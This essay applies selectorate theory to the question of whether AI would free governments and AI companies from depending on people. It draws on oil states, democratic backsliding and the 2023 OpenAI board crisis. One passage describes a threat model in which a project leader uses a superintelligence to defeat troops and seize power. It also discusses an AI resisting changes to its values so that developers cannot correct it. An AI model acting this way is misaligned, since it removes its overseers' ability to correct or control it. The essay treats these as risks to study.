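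Changes in staffing are better evidence of whether a firm could do without people than its rate of AI use. Even if every accountant in a company uses AI, a strike by the accountants still stops the accounts. So far, the changes in staffing are small. In a Goldman Sachs survey of small American businesses, 84% of owners who used AI reported no change in their workforce because of it and 6% reported cuts, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). But layoffs can miss part of the change, because a firm that skips a hire also ends up with fewer workers who could strike. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that small firms were about four times as likely to skip a hire as to lay someone off.

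The American military has adopted AI faster than business has. Its AI users rose from about 80,000 to 1.5 million within a year, according to *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026). By September 2026, its generative AI portal, GenAI.mil, had drawn more than 2 million users in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). The Pentagon has about 3 million military and civilian personnel, but *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) puts the number of heavy users at about 500,000.

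These numbers are weak evidence of whether soldiers could still refuse an order. Early users praised the portal mainly for writing memos, making slides and drafting award nominations, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. The share of weapons that can operate without a person's agreement would be a more relevant measure, but user counts do not show it. Smith reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer said at a May conference that warfighting systems remained the department's main focus, but the AI he described helps soldiers decide faster.

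All these figures describe how much organisations needed people in 2025 and 2026. They are not evidence that the need will stay at that level, because AI is improving quickly and organisations often take years to reorganise around a new technology.

### Chips, electricity and other countries

Even a government with no human soldiers or officials would need people to make chips, run data centres and keep the power on, and these people could refuse to work. Power-station operators could stop a data centre within minutes, whereas chip-factory workers could only prevent the controller from replacing its chips or adding more, which might take years to matter.

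These jobs also employ few people. Like the leader with one essential bloc, a controller that depended only on chip engineers and power-station crews could pay them very well and neglect everyone else. Their position would protect the public only if they used it on the public's behalf, and they might eventually lose it. Carvalho thinks AI companies could buy their energy suppliers and chip manufacturers, and capable robots could eventually do the physical work.

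Foreign governments may control some of the supplies. A country with rare minerals, for instance, could bargain with them. But Carvalho expects the countries with the best AI, above all the United States, to have most of the leverage. American companies could withdraw AI labour from another country, much as a union calls a strike.

This would be harder if AI became cheap enough for each country to develop and run its own systems, a possibility Carvalho took more seriously after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. However, he argues that the break between elites and workers does not depend on how concentrated the AI industry is. Cheap AI might protect a country from foreign controllers without protecting its citizens from their own government.

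Rival states can also change what a government needs from its own people. South Korea's and Taiwan's governments faced hostile neighbours. A government in that position with transformative AI might invest in robots and data centres instead of workers. Kulveit and his colleagues list competition between states among the main reasons to expect governments to replace people with AI.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

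AI systems could take over some of the restraint that soldiers and officials now provide. O'Keefe and colleagues have proposed that developers build AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would serve the people the agents work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the proposal extends existing law, which assumes that human agents keep their own duty to obey the law while acting for someone else.

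The AI company Anthropic has adopted a similar aim. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and the company also uses the document in training. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes a passage from it that compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. In that passage, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". The document shows what Anthropic intends, but not whether a model would hold to it under pressure.

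In the model, an AI system that reliably refused would resemble an essential supporter whom nobody could bribe. Unlike other supporters, it would ask for nothing, so it might block a coup or a massacre without giving the leader any reason to build a clinic. A government that controlled the legislature could also make neglect, or even repression, legal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) discusses systems that would follow both the letter and the spirit of the law, and would accept law as a standard instead of obeying only to avoid penalties. Such a system might be harder to satisfy with a technicality, but it would still have to work out which laws were valid.

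That could be difficult in the situations that matter most. Forethought asks what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about what is legal. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief has a plausible claim to command military robots. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the robots' makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never specify which takes priority, so the robots obey some illegal orders.

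The people who write the rules can also change them. According to Lawfare's critique, a real constitution protects people by limiting their ruler's power, and Anthropic's document does not set out to do this. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks it is far too early to make the document hard to amend, because the company will need to correct mistakes. But the company could also weaken an easily amended document. The text has already changed in substance. A commentary from the University of Oxford points out that the 2023 version referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the 2026 version does not use the term "human rights".

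Human soldiers decide separately whether to obey, so a leader who wins over one regiment may still fail with the next. Copies of one AI system would tend to make the same decision, and a single change in training could make them all obey. Forethought therefore recommends that militaries buy AI from several providers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. A head of state would then need several suppliers and commanders to cooperate, even if the army had very few soldiers.

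## Whether a democracy would keep answering to its citizens

In a democracy, election rules determine how many supporters a leader needs, so automation alone would not shrink the winning coalition. This is a gap in the argument that AI would free leaders from the people they govern. As long as votes decided who held office, a democratic government would still have to please much of the public, and its past conduct would remain a fairly good guide to its conduct with AI.

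Retired people show that a group's votes can be enough to win it government support. Most of them no longer work and few could serve in an army, yet democratic governments spend heavily on their pensions and health care. If AI took everyone's job, all voters would be in roughly the same position as pensioners today.

But a leader who abolished elections to save money on pensions would also take the vote away from workers, taxpayers and soldiers, whom the government needs and who could resist. A voter therefore doesn't have to be useful to the government as long as elections continue, though elections may last only if enough voters are useful.

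A leader can break the rules openly by cancelling an election or ignoring the result. A leader can also keep holding elections but make them meaningless by taking over the courts, the news media and the commission that counts the votes. Either way, the leader succeeds only if judges, officials, police officers and potential protesters let it happen.

### When leaders change the rules

According to selectorate theory, every leader would like to need fewer supporters. In their 2008 model, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith added a revolutionary who promises to replace the system with one in which the leader needs the support of half the population. People join the revolt if they expect to gain more than they lose by joining. Public goods make people more content, but some, such as freedom of speech and assembly, also make a revolt more likely to succeed.

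In their numerical example, the population and the selectorate are the same 10,000 people. A leader is safe from revolt with fewer than 39 essential supporters, because people have too little freedom to organise one, or with more than 662, because people are fairly satisfied. A leader between those numbers can face a revolt because people are dissatisfied and free enough to organise.

A leader with between 39 and 662 essential supporters can prevent a revolt by cutting public goods to the level a leader with 39 would provide, or by raising them to the level a leader with 662 would provide. Under the example's formula, a revolt would have about a 35% chance of success at the lower level and 96% at the higher one, but people at the higher level have little reason to attempt it. Leaders in this range prefer to cut public goods if they have up to 494 essential supporters and to raise them if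 they have more.

Cutting public goods also makes it easier to shrink the coalition. Supporters normally oppose a purge because they don't know who will lose their places, so a leader has to surprise them. In July 1979, days after becoming president of Iraq, Saddam Hussein called a meeting of leading officials and announced that he had discovered a plot, which he had probably invented. He named 68 supposed plotters one by one and had them leave the room. Those who remained cheered him, and 22 of the 68 were later executed. If a leader has already cut public goods, private goods make up more of supporters' reward, so they gain more from surviving a purge.

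Fear of revolt can also push a leader to widen his coalition. In the Harvard Growth Lab talk, Bueno de Mesquita gave Jerry Rawlings of Ghana as the classic example of a leader who did this to stay in power. The threat often works through the people around the leader. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith point out that insiders removed the presidents of Algeria and Sudan in 2019 after weeks of mass protests. If machines guarded a president, protesters would have fewer people to win over.

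### What AI revenue would do in the model

In the 2008 model, free revenue such as oil income makes revolt more tempting when the coalition is small, because ordinary people would get much more of the money under a democracy. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's simulations, more free revenue typically widens the range of coalition sizes at which leaders face revolt and respond by cutting public goods.

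Solving Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's equations for two leaders suggests what might happen if AI replaced taxpayers, though they do not report these results. One leader needs the support of 5,000 of the 10,000 people, as in a democracy, and the other needs 39. The democracy raises about 124,600 in taxes. In the AI case, either leader receives that amount without taxing anyone, whatever public goods the government provides.

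| Essential supporters | Public goods, with taxes | Surplus, with taxes | Public goods, with AI revenue | Surplus, with AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 611 | 1,200 | 577 | 4,700 |
| 39 | 234 | 22,700 | 30 | 87,500 |

When citizens stop paying taxes, the democratic leader provides only about 6% less in public goods, because citizens' votes still count. The leader with 39 supporters provides 87% less, because most of that leader's spending on public goods was meant to raise tax revenue. Even a leader with almost no essential supporters would have provided about 156 units for that reason.

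Election rules therefore protect citizens more after automation than before it, but the leader also has more to gain by removing those rules. Cutting the number of essential supporters from 5,000 to 39 would increase the surplus by about 21,000 with taxes and by about 83,000 with AI revenue. A democratic leader who never tried to escape the voters before automation might have had a much weaker reason to try.

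### The claim that large coalitions are safe

The founders of selectorate theory are optimistic about countries above the cut point, the coalition size beyond which members can gain only by enlarging the coalition. In the Harvard Growth Lab talk, Bueno de Mesquita said that, by his and Smith's estimate, no country past that point had ever had a successful coup or revolution. In his example, the cut point was about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

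Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's 2022 study is consistent with this. After allowing for other influences, they found that the variance of changes in coalition size was about 0.01 for a country with a score of 0.4 and 0.001 for one with a score of 0.8. Even a high risk of revolt or a coup had little effect on the largest coalitions. If these countries are stable because coalition members would lose by shrinking the coalition, AI might not threaten their stability.

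One problem is how the founders measure coalition size. Their newer index combines the independence of the body that monitors elections, the autonomy of opposition parties, the barriers to forming a party, and whether a family, army or single party controls the succession. A leader who takes over the election commission therefore lowers the country's score, and if a coup follows a few years later, the country may already be below the cut point. The claim could then be true even if many countries once above the cut point had declined and later had coups.

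An elected leader can also dismantle democracy from within, without a coup or a revolution. In their 2008 article, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith observe that many democratically elected leaders turn their countries into dictatorships, while few dictators willingly democratize theirs.

The cut point may also move. In the example with 10,000 people, if the coalition shrank from 5,000 to 39, the yearly payoff for a supporter who kept a place would rise from 25.2 to 29.6 with taxes and from 25.0 to 33.7 with AI revenue. Fewer than 1% of supporters could keep their places, so most voters would still have good reason to object. The temptation to shrink the coalition would be greatest for those confident of staying in it, such as the leader's closest allies or the owners of the AI systems that supplied the revenue.

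Every country used as evidence for the founders' claim also had a government that needed human workers, officials and soldiers, so these cases cannot show how a large coalition would fare if the government did not need such people.

### Why rulers shared power

Several writers argue that democracies have been secure because their citizens were useful. Kulveit and his colleagues make a version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews explanations for why elites agreed to give other people the vote. Employers came to need educated workers, and governments needed taxes and large armies. Economic growth also reduced inequality in some countries, so the rich had less to fear from poor voters.

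The military explanation is the most specific. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Governments were asking people to risk their lives, and the vote was a more credible reward than a promise of future generosity, because soldiers could use it to hold the government to its word. If drones did most of the fighting, governments would no longer need to offer people the vote in return for military service.

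Von Knebel doubts that fear of armed citizens was the main cause of democratization. Countries with more guns are not noticeably more democratic, and Libyans, who had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, still needed NATO's air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Acemoglu and Robinson give more weight to unrest, and von Knebel himself quotes the British prime minister Earl Grey, who said that the aim of electoral reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Automated armies would be the more dangerous technology on von Knebel's account, and surveillance on Acemoglu and Robinson's.

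Von Knebel chose to study transitions that rulers led or assisted and mostly left out revolutions, so his review was likely to find that democracy served rulers' interests. The reason for granting the vote can also differ from the reason for keeping it. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, and neither government tried to take the vote back from the people it no longer conscripted. But both still needed volunteers and taxpayers, so this shows only that a democracy can survive losing one kind of dependence on its citizens.

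Von Knebel attributes democracies' survival to their advantages over dictatorships. He cites an estimate that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20%, and research suggesting that democracies win more of their wars and correct mistakes faster. AI could weaken these advantages. The Soviet Union could not process enough information to plan its economy well, but a future dictatorship with AI might. It could also provide good services, as the Gulf monarchies do, and be popular enough to last.

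*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that free institutions are "not necessarily self-enforcing". It uses Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of a narrow corridor, in which the state is strong enough to serve people and society is strong enough to restrain the state. Industrial jobs helped to create this balance. The paper cites research by van Noort suggesting that manufacturing employment makes mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. Workers who lost such jobs to AI would lose their ability to strike and some of their ability to organise.

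A state could also become too weak to enforce its laws or protect people if private groups had powerful AI and it did not. Citizens could still choose their leader in fair elections, but the leader could do little for them. Selectorate theory does not cover this case, because it assumes whoever wins office controls the revenue and can spend it as announced.

AI could strengthen citizens too. Bullock and colleagues suggest that personal AI agents could help people organise, negotiate and take part in policy decisions. These tools might replace some of the organising power that people once got from working together, but not the power to strike. A government that could switch them off might do so when they became inconvenient.

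Goldstein and Salib (2026) are more hopeful in *Liberalism Forever*, arguing that people who worry about permanent catastrophe underestimate the forces that have steered liberal societies, meaning democracies with market economies, past similar predicted crises. Democracies have survived industrialisation, world wars and economic depression. But in those crises governments faced people who could strike, fight or withhold taxes. The record of democratic institutions therefore has the same weakness as an individual leader's, because both formed while governments needed people.

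### Control by force

*By strong default, ASI will end liberal democracy* reaches a pessimistic conclusion that does not depend on whether citizens are economically useful. It describes a scenario in which DARPA, the American military's research agency, develops the first superintelligence and the head of the project decides to seize power. If the president sent troops to capture the data centres, the superintelligence could defeat them, and the project could ignore any law Congress passed. Elections would continue only if whoever controlled the system allowed them.

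The author sees two ways this might not happen. AI might progress slowly, with many people controlling it at each stage, so that no new system could overpower all copies of the previous one. Or the superintelligence might protect democracy and refuse orders to violate people's rights. It would then have to resist later attempts to change its values, so its developers could not correct a mistake in those values. The people training it would also have to accept outside oversight before they became too powerful for anyone to impose it on them.

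One commenter replied that DARPA would probably hand control to the government, and that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, did not use them to take over. The comparison is weak because Oppenheimer would have needed pilots, soldiers and officials who answered to the president, whereas the imagined project leader would not need such people.

A better objection is that several countries and companies are developing advanced AI, so perhaps none will gain a decisive lead. Military superiority has also often failed to produce political control, as in the US wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan. But the United States relied on human soldiers and on voters who grew tired of the fighting, so those wars are weak evidence about a ruler who needed neither.

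If somebody gained such a lead, the formal size of the winning coalition would no longer matter. But the essay's scenario is extreme, and a democracy could stop answering to its citizens long before anyone had superintelligence.

### Oil as the nearest test

Governments funded by oil are the closest historical comparison to a government that can get its income from AI. A rentier state gets much of its revenue from rents, such as payments for oil sold abroad, that few of its citizens help to produce. The economist Hossein Mahdavy developed the idea in his 1970 work on Iran. A rentier government can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say in how it spends the money. It can also buy support and pay for a larger security force.

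Michael Ross tested the idea in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. The pattern also appeared outside the Middle East. Ross found some support for the roles of low taxes, public spending and repression, and for the explanation that oil wealth does not move people into the kinds of education and work that help them organise.

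Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Countries with oil may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil, and a badly governed country may rely on oil because it has failed to build other industries. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared countries with themselves over time, using data going back as far as 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources, and in many of their tests, greater reliance accompanied more democracy.

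Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil's political effects had changed. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit. Then many governments nationalised their oil industries and took a much larger share. Andersen and Ross found that oil has made transitions to democracy less likely since about 1980. Their explanation fits the theory, since oil can free a ruler from depending on taxpayers only if the ruler gets the money. But it also limits their evidence to a few decades, which makes it harder to rule out the Middle East's other political differences as the cause.

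These studies are mainly about whether dictatorships become democracies. The question about AI is closer to whether existing democracies survive a windfall. David Wiens, Paul Poast and William Clark studied the two questions separately in *The Political Resource Curse* (2014). They found that greater dependence on resources made autocracies less likely to become democratic but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived.

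Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found a similar contrast when they tested their 2008 model. They built an index of the freedoms that help people organise, using civil liberties, radio ownership, strikes and whether governments published their tax revenue. In countries with the smallest coalitions and rising unrest, an increase in oil revenue or foreign aid worth 10% of GDP was associated with a fall in the index of about a fifth of a standard deviation five years later. In countries with the largest coalitions, this revenue had no significant effect.

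Under selectorate theory, a leader with a large coalition should spend much of a windfall on public goods. The test showed only that freedom did not measurably decline. It does not show that leaders spent windfalls this way, since the index does not include goods such as hospitals or schools.

In countries with small coalitions, oil's estimated effect on freedom was at least as large when unrest was falling as when it was rising. This also counts against the model's explanation, because if leaders restrict freedom out of fear of revolt, oil should matter mainly when unrest is rising. Oil may therefore reduce freedom even when the ruler has no particular reason to fear the public.

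The results for political institutions are also mixed. When unrest was rising, oil was associated with smaller coalitions five years later. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found no significant difference in this effect between large and small coalitions when they used their own measure of coalition size, but they did find one when they used Polity's democracy score. Foreign aid, which is also free revenue, was associated with a move towards democracy where the coalition was already fairly large and unrest was rising. Free revenue therefore does not have the same effect everywhere, but the evidence that large coalitions protect institutions from oil is weaker than the evidence that they protect freedoms.

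### Norway and Venezuela

Norway is the usual example of a democracy that survived an oil windfall. It had adopted universal suffrage more than fifty years before companies discovered a large oil field off its coast in 1969. Its politicians later put much of the government's oil income into a national investment fund and limited how much of the money they could spend each year. Norwegians still pay high taxes, so the government chose to remain dependent on its taxpayers.

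This is what selectorate theory predicts for a country with a large coalition. It also suggests that people who are already rich may have less reason to fight over a windfall. But Norway is one country, and oil has never provided half of its GDP. Its government still needs workers and still conscripts young people. It has never been able to live entirely on oil revenue, as a government might be able to live entirely on revenue from AI.

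Venezuela had also been a democracy for decades when voters elected Hugo Chávez president in 1998. He introduced a new constitution, and in 2004 his supporters in the legislature enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32, which let them fill it with allies. Oil money helped him pay for popular social programmes. But Venezuela had produced oil throughout its democratic decades, so oil alone cannot explain why its democracy declined when it did.

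Chávez had plenty of oil, but he still needed soldiers to protect him and workers to run the wells. In April 2002, military officers removed him from office for about two days, and other soldiers helped bring him back. That December, employees of the state oil company went on strike and production collapsed. He stayed in power by dismissing around 18,000 of them and finding others to do the work.

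### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend the comparison to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays. Economists use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of some resource-rich countries to have bad governments and poor populations. Drago and Laine argue that AGI could have a similar effect, because governments and companies that could earn more by investing in AI than in people would have less reason to pay for schools, decent wages or anything else that helps people flourish.

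They do not think this outcome is inevitable. They recommend technical defences that protect against AI disasters without requiring one authority to control everything, AI tools that keep ordinary people economically useful, and stronger democratic institutions. Stronger institutions would protect the rules that give citizens influence, and useful work would give citizens the means to defend those rules. Norway already had strong democratic institutions and an economically useful population when it found oil.

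The comparison with oil states may understate the danger. Oil can replace a government's taxes, but the government still needs soldiers to protect it and officials to carry out its decisions. These people have families and expect something in return. AI could also replace much of their work, so a ruler with AI could depend on people in fewer ways than the ruler of an oil state does.

The comparison with oil may be too pessimistic in other ways. Oil often makes a country's other industries less competitive, while AI could make most goods and services cheaper. Even a leader who cared only slightly about the public could then give everyone a comfortable life at little cost. Oil revenue also usually goes straight to the state, whereas AI revenue would go first to private companies. A government would have to tax those companies or take them over, and companies and voters might both resist a takeover.

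Part of the comparison depends on whether owners can move their wealth. Von Knebel cites Carles Boix's argument that elites accept democracy more readily when they can move their money abroad, because voters then cannot tax them heavily. Oil fields cannot move, so their owners have more to fear from elections. AI companies can move software and money easily, but large data centres and their power supplies are much harder to move. Owners of those assets might have more reason than today's software companies to oppose a democracy whose voters wanted to share the profits.

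### Elected leaders who weaken elections

Democracies can also decline without free revenue or AI. In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo observed that open coups had become less common, while elected leaders increasingly weakened the limits on their own power step by step, often legally, through new laws and appointments.

A leader can change the number of supporters he needs by rewriting the rules, as happened in Hungary. Viktor Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010 and used them to adopt a new constitution and a new election law. In 2014 it won two-thirds again, with about 45% of the party-list vote. Every adult citizen could still vote, so the selectorate had not shrunk, but the government could now change the constitution with the support of less than half of the voters.

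Such cases are common enough to matter. Von Knebel cites data showing that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, and a study by Boese and colleagues that counted 36 democratic breakdowns since the early 1990s. Democracies that had begun to decline avoided breakdown only about a fifth of the time. The 42 countries include some that were already autocracies, and researchers disagree about how to judge gradual decline, so these figures are better evidence of a pattern than of its exact size.

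All these governments needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, but their leaders still weakened elections. Material dependence alone is therefore not enough to keep a democracy in place. Many voters kept supporting these leaders because they liked their policies or disliked the opposition more. A democracy could stop answering to much of the public while its economy still depended on them.

That makes the optimistic claim about large coalitions harder to accept, but it also weakens the claim that democracy exists only because rulers need people's work. If that need were the only cause, countries with similar economies should have similar political systems. Parties, courts and voters' attitudes clearly matter too, and a democracy where they are strong might keep holding elections for some time after AI had replaced most workers.

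Boese and colleagues found that richer democracies were less likely to begin declining, but that wealth did not protect them once the decline started. If AI made a democracy much richer, it might therefore make a first attack on the courts or the election commission less likely without making the country better at stopping one. Stopping such attacks has so far depended on officials who refuse to cooperate, workers who strike and soldiers who will not fire on protesters. A leader who weakened elections after AI had replaced those people would meet less resistance than Chávez or Orbán could have expected.

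## On whom the leaders of AI companies depend

The public does not elect the head of an AI company, so election rules would not protect people the company no longer needed. Any restraint on its leader has to come from directors, investors, staff, suppliers, customers and governments. AI could weaken the influence of some of these groups much sooner than that of others.

### Hewlett-Packard and other companies

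In *Dictator's Handbook V*, a blog post about their book, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2011) compare large listed companies to autocracies with rigged elections. Millions of shareholders can vote, but the essential supporters are senior executives, directors and perhaps a few large institutional investors. They argue that banks kept paying huge bonuses after the 2008 financial crisis because the bonuses kept these essential supporters happy and the angry small shareholders were no threat.

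*Holding On To Power* (2024), an extract from *The Dictator's Handbook*, applies the theory to Carly Fiorina, who ran the computer maker Hewlett-Packard from 1999 to 2005. She inherited the 14-member board that had appointed her, which included three relatives of the founders. Within two years the board had shrunk to ten. In 2001 she announced a merger with a rival, Compaq, which gave her a chance to bring in new directors. Two of the founders' sons campaigned against the merger among shareholders and lost. By 2002, five of the 11 directors came from Compaq. In 2004 directors' pay doubled to at least $200,000 each, while the dividend stayed at 32 cents a share.

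Fiorina still lost her job in February 2005. The share price had fallen to about $20, from about $53 just before her appointment. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith explain that some directors owned so many shares that higher fees could not make up for their losses. These directors wanted what ordinary shareholders wanted, so the case supports Gallagher and Hanson's point that a coalition's membership matters as well as its size. But the case is weak evidence for selectorate theory, because a board with no interest in political manoeuvres might also have dismissed a chief executive with those results.

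In a broader test, *The Political Economy of Corporate Fraud* (2004), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared 372 randomly chosen American companies with 91 that had allegedly committed accounting fraud. They estimated coalition size from the number of officers and directors and the number of officers who received stock. Among companies not suspected of fraud, having three more coalition members was associated with a fall in insiders' share of the rewards from about 4% to 3%, and with faster growth in market value. The link with performance was weaker when they compared each company with itself over time, though they had only about three years of data per company.

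They also found that companies with larger coalitions were more likely to commit fraud. A chief executive who needs more supporters is easier to dismiss for poor results, and so has more reason to fake good ones. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith point out that a company can't fake a large dividend, because it needs the cash to pay it, but it can exaggerate its revenue. An AI company can exaggerate much of its safety record too, because outsiders rely on the company's own account of its tests. Needing more supporters can therefore lead the company's leaders to falsify its safety record instead of improving its conduct.

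### Whom an AI company needs

| Group | What it can withhold | What could weaken its influence |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | The leader's job | Staff or investors who refuse to accept their decision |
| Investors | Money for computing and salaries | Large profits, or other willing investors |
| Researchers | Their work, which they could take to a rival | AI that does the research |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Computing power | Other suppliers, or the company's own chips and data centres |
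| Customers | Revenue | The lack of an equally good product elsewhere |
| Governments | Contracts and legal permission | Their own need for the company's AI |

In this table, members of the public have influence only as customers or through their governments. Even a company with a very large coalition would serve its shareholders, and it can raise its share price by replacing workers or spending less on safety.

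Fortune (2026) reported in May that OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI company were all moving towards selling shares to the public. According to selectorate theory, this could make their leaders more secure, because a larger pool of shareholders makes each insider easier to replace unless a few owners keep most of the votes. But listed companies must disclose more. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith note that disclosure rules made it hard for Fiorina to use the merger to purge her board before her opponents could react.

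### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 shows that people without a vote can be essential. A nonprofit board controlled the company, and neither staff nor investors could vote on who ran it. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. One of the four, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, later testified that he had spent about a year collecting evidence of "a consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*. Altman denies being dishonest.

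Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman. By the end of the following Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join him there unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever changed sides and signed too. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI's Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026) quotes his explanation: "I felt that had I not done this, the company would be destroyed." The board also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI leaders, but the talks failed. Altman returned on 22 November, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him stayed on the board.

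The directors had the formal power to remove Altman, but they could not run OpenAI without its staff. Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, said in June 2026 that the company would probably have fallen apart if Altman had not returned, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). This supports the broad claim about dependence better than it supports selectorate theory, which defines essential supporters as people with a formal say in choosing the leader.

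Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave much more credible. In their letter, which Personnel Today quotes, the employees said Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them. Without that promise, leaving would have been riskier, and many employees might have waited to see what the board did next.

But Microsoft needed the staff too. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said that Microsoft had "all the IP rights and all the capability". The American Bazaar reports that he later defended this claim as an attempt to reassure customers. He also testified that he had been "very worried that the employees were going to leave en masse", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, 'amateur city'*. Courthouse News reports that he wanted to stop Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from starting a new company or joining Google. He would have had less reason to worry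 about where the staff went if the technology alone had been enough.

Some employees may have signed for reasons other than trust in Altman. The crisis threatened a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him, later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support him. Whatever their reasons, the employees used their influence to bring back a leader whom the directors responsible for OpenAI's public mission did not trust. A leader who depends on staff has to satisfy them, and their interests may differ from the public's.

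Suppose AI had allowed OpenAI to operate with a tenth of its employees. The board would have needed 77 people, and 23 had not signed. If the right people had been willing to stay, it could have won by persuading another 54. It could have offered each of them a great deal. Automation would have weakened the staff, but in this case it would have helped the board against the chief executive. OpenAI would have remained as dependent on Microsoft, which supplied its computing power at a discount.

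### The 2026 employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that research. The statement had 1,171 signatories on 29 July and more than 1,200 soon afterwards.

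In the 2023 letter, OpenAI employees threatened to quit if three directors refused their demands. The 2026 statement contains no such threat, and its request is to a government instead of an employer. Many of its signatories were company leaders, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI helped shape the wording, Altman told reporters in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) quotes supportive statements from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

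The statement is weak evidence of how much power employees have, because their leaders largely agreed with them. It would be better evidence if a company had resisted its demands and then given in. The signatories also disagreed about what to do. The Decoder describes an OpenAI researcher who did not know what form the tools should take and a Google employee who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good.

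The statement may still make later pressure easier to organise. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". An employee who refuses to work on a dangerous system takes less risk if colleagues and people at rival companies are likely to refuse too. But if AI could do the work, the work might continue even if everyone refused.

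### When AI leads the research

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its AI model, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures, and people still supervised the work that Claude led.

Anthropic might still slow down if it lost 26% of its researchers, because the work Claude led might stop if the people supervising Claude left, and the tasks people still lead may be the ones the rest of the work depends on. A better measure of the researchers' influence would be how much of the work could continue for a month without them, which Anthropic's figure does not show. But the figure's rapid rise suggests that researchers' influence could decline quickly.

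Researchers can restrain a company by refusing a task, warning outsiders about it or leaving. Automation would make all three less effective. The company's model could do a task they refused, unless it refused too. Fewer people would know enough about a project to warn anyone, and the remaining researchers might not understand all the work AI had done.

Employees who left would also hurt the company less. Seven OpenAI leaders were able to leave and found Anthropic because the knowledge they took with them was scarce and valuable. If the best researcher were the company's own AI model, people who left could not take it. They would need a comparable model and a great deal of computing power to compete.

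Researchers who expect AI to replace them have a reason to ask for lasting protections while their employers still need them. They might ask for a legal right to report dangers, or for outsiders to have a say in how the company uses its most capable systems. Higher pay would benefit them now but would not restrain the company after it replaced them.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it could not make its models adequately safe. It dropped that promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

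One explanation is that Anthropic's incentives changed. The promise demanded little of the company while its models were too weak to require a pause, and it helped attract researchers who cared about safety. By 2026, a pause could have cost the company a great deal of revenue and put it behind its competitors. On this reading, the promise was good conduct that circumstances made easy, and Anthropic dropped it when keeping it became hard.

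The other explanation is that Anthropic honestly changed its mind. It may have expected rivals to make similar promises, or governments to require them, and then concluded that pausing alone would do harm. *Pacing the Frontier* also says that companies are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". But its signatories work for companies that benefit from continuing, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

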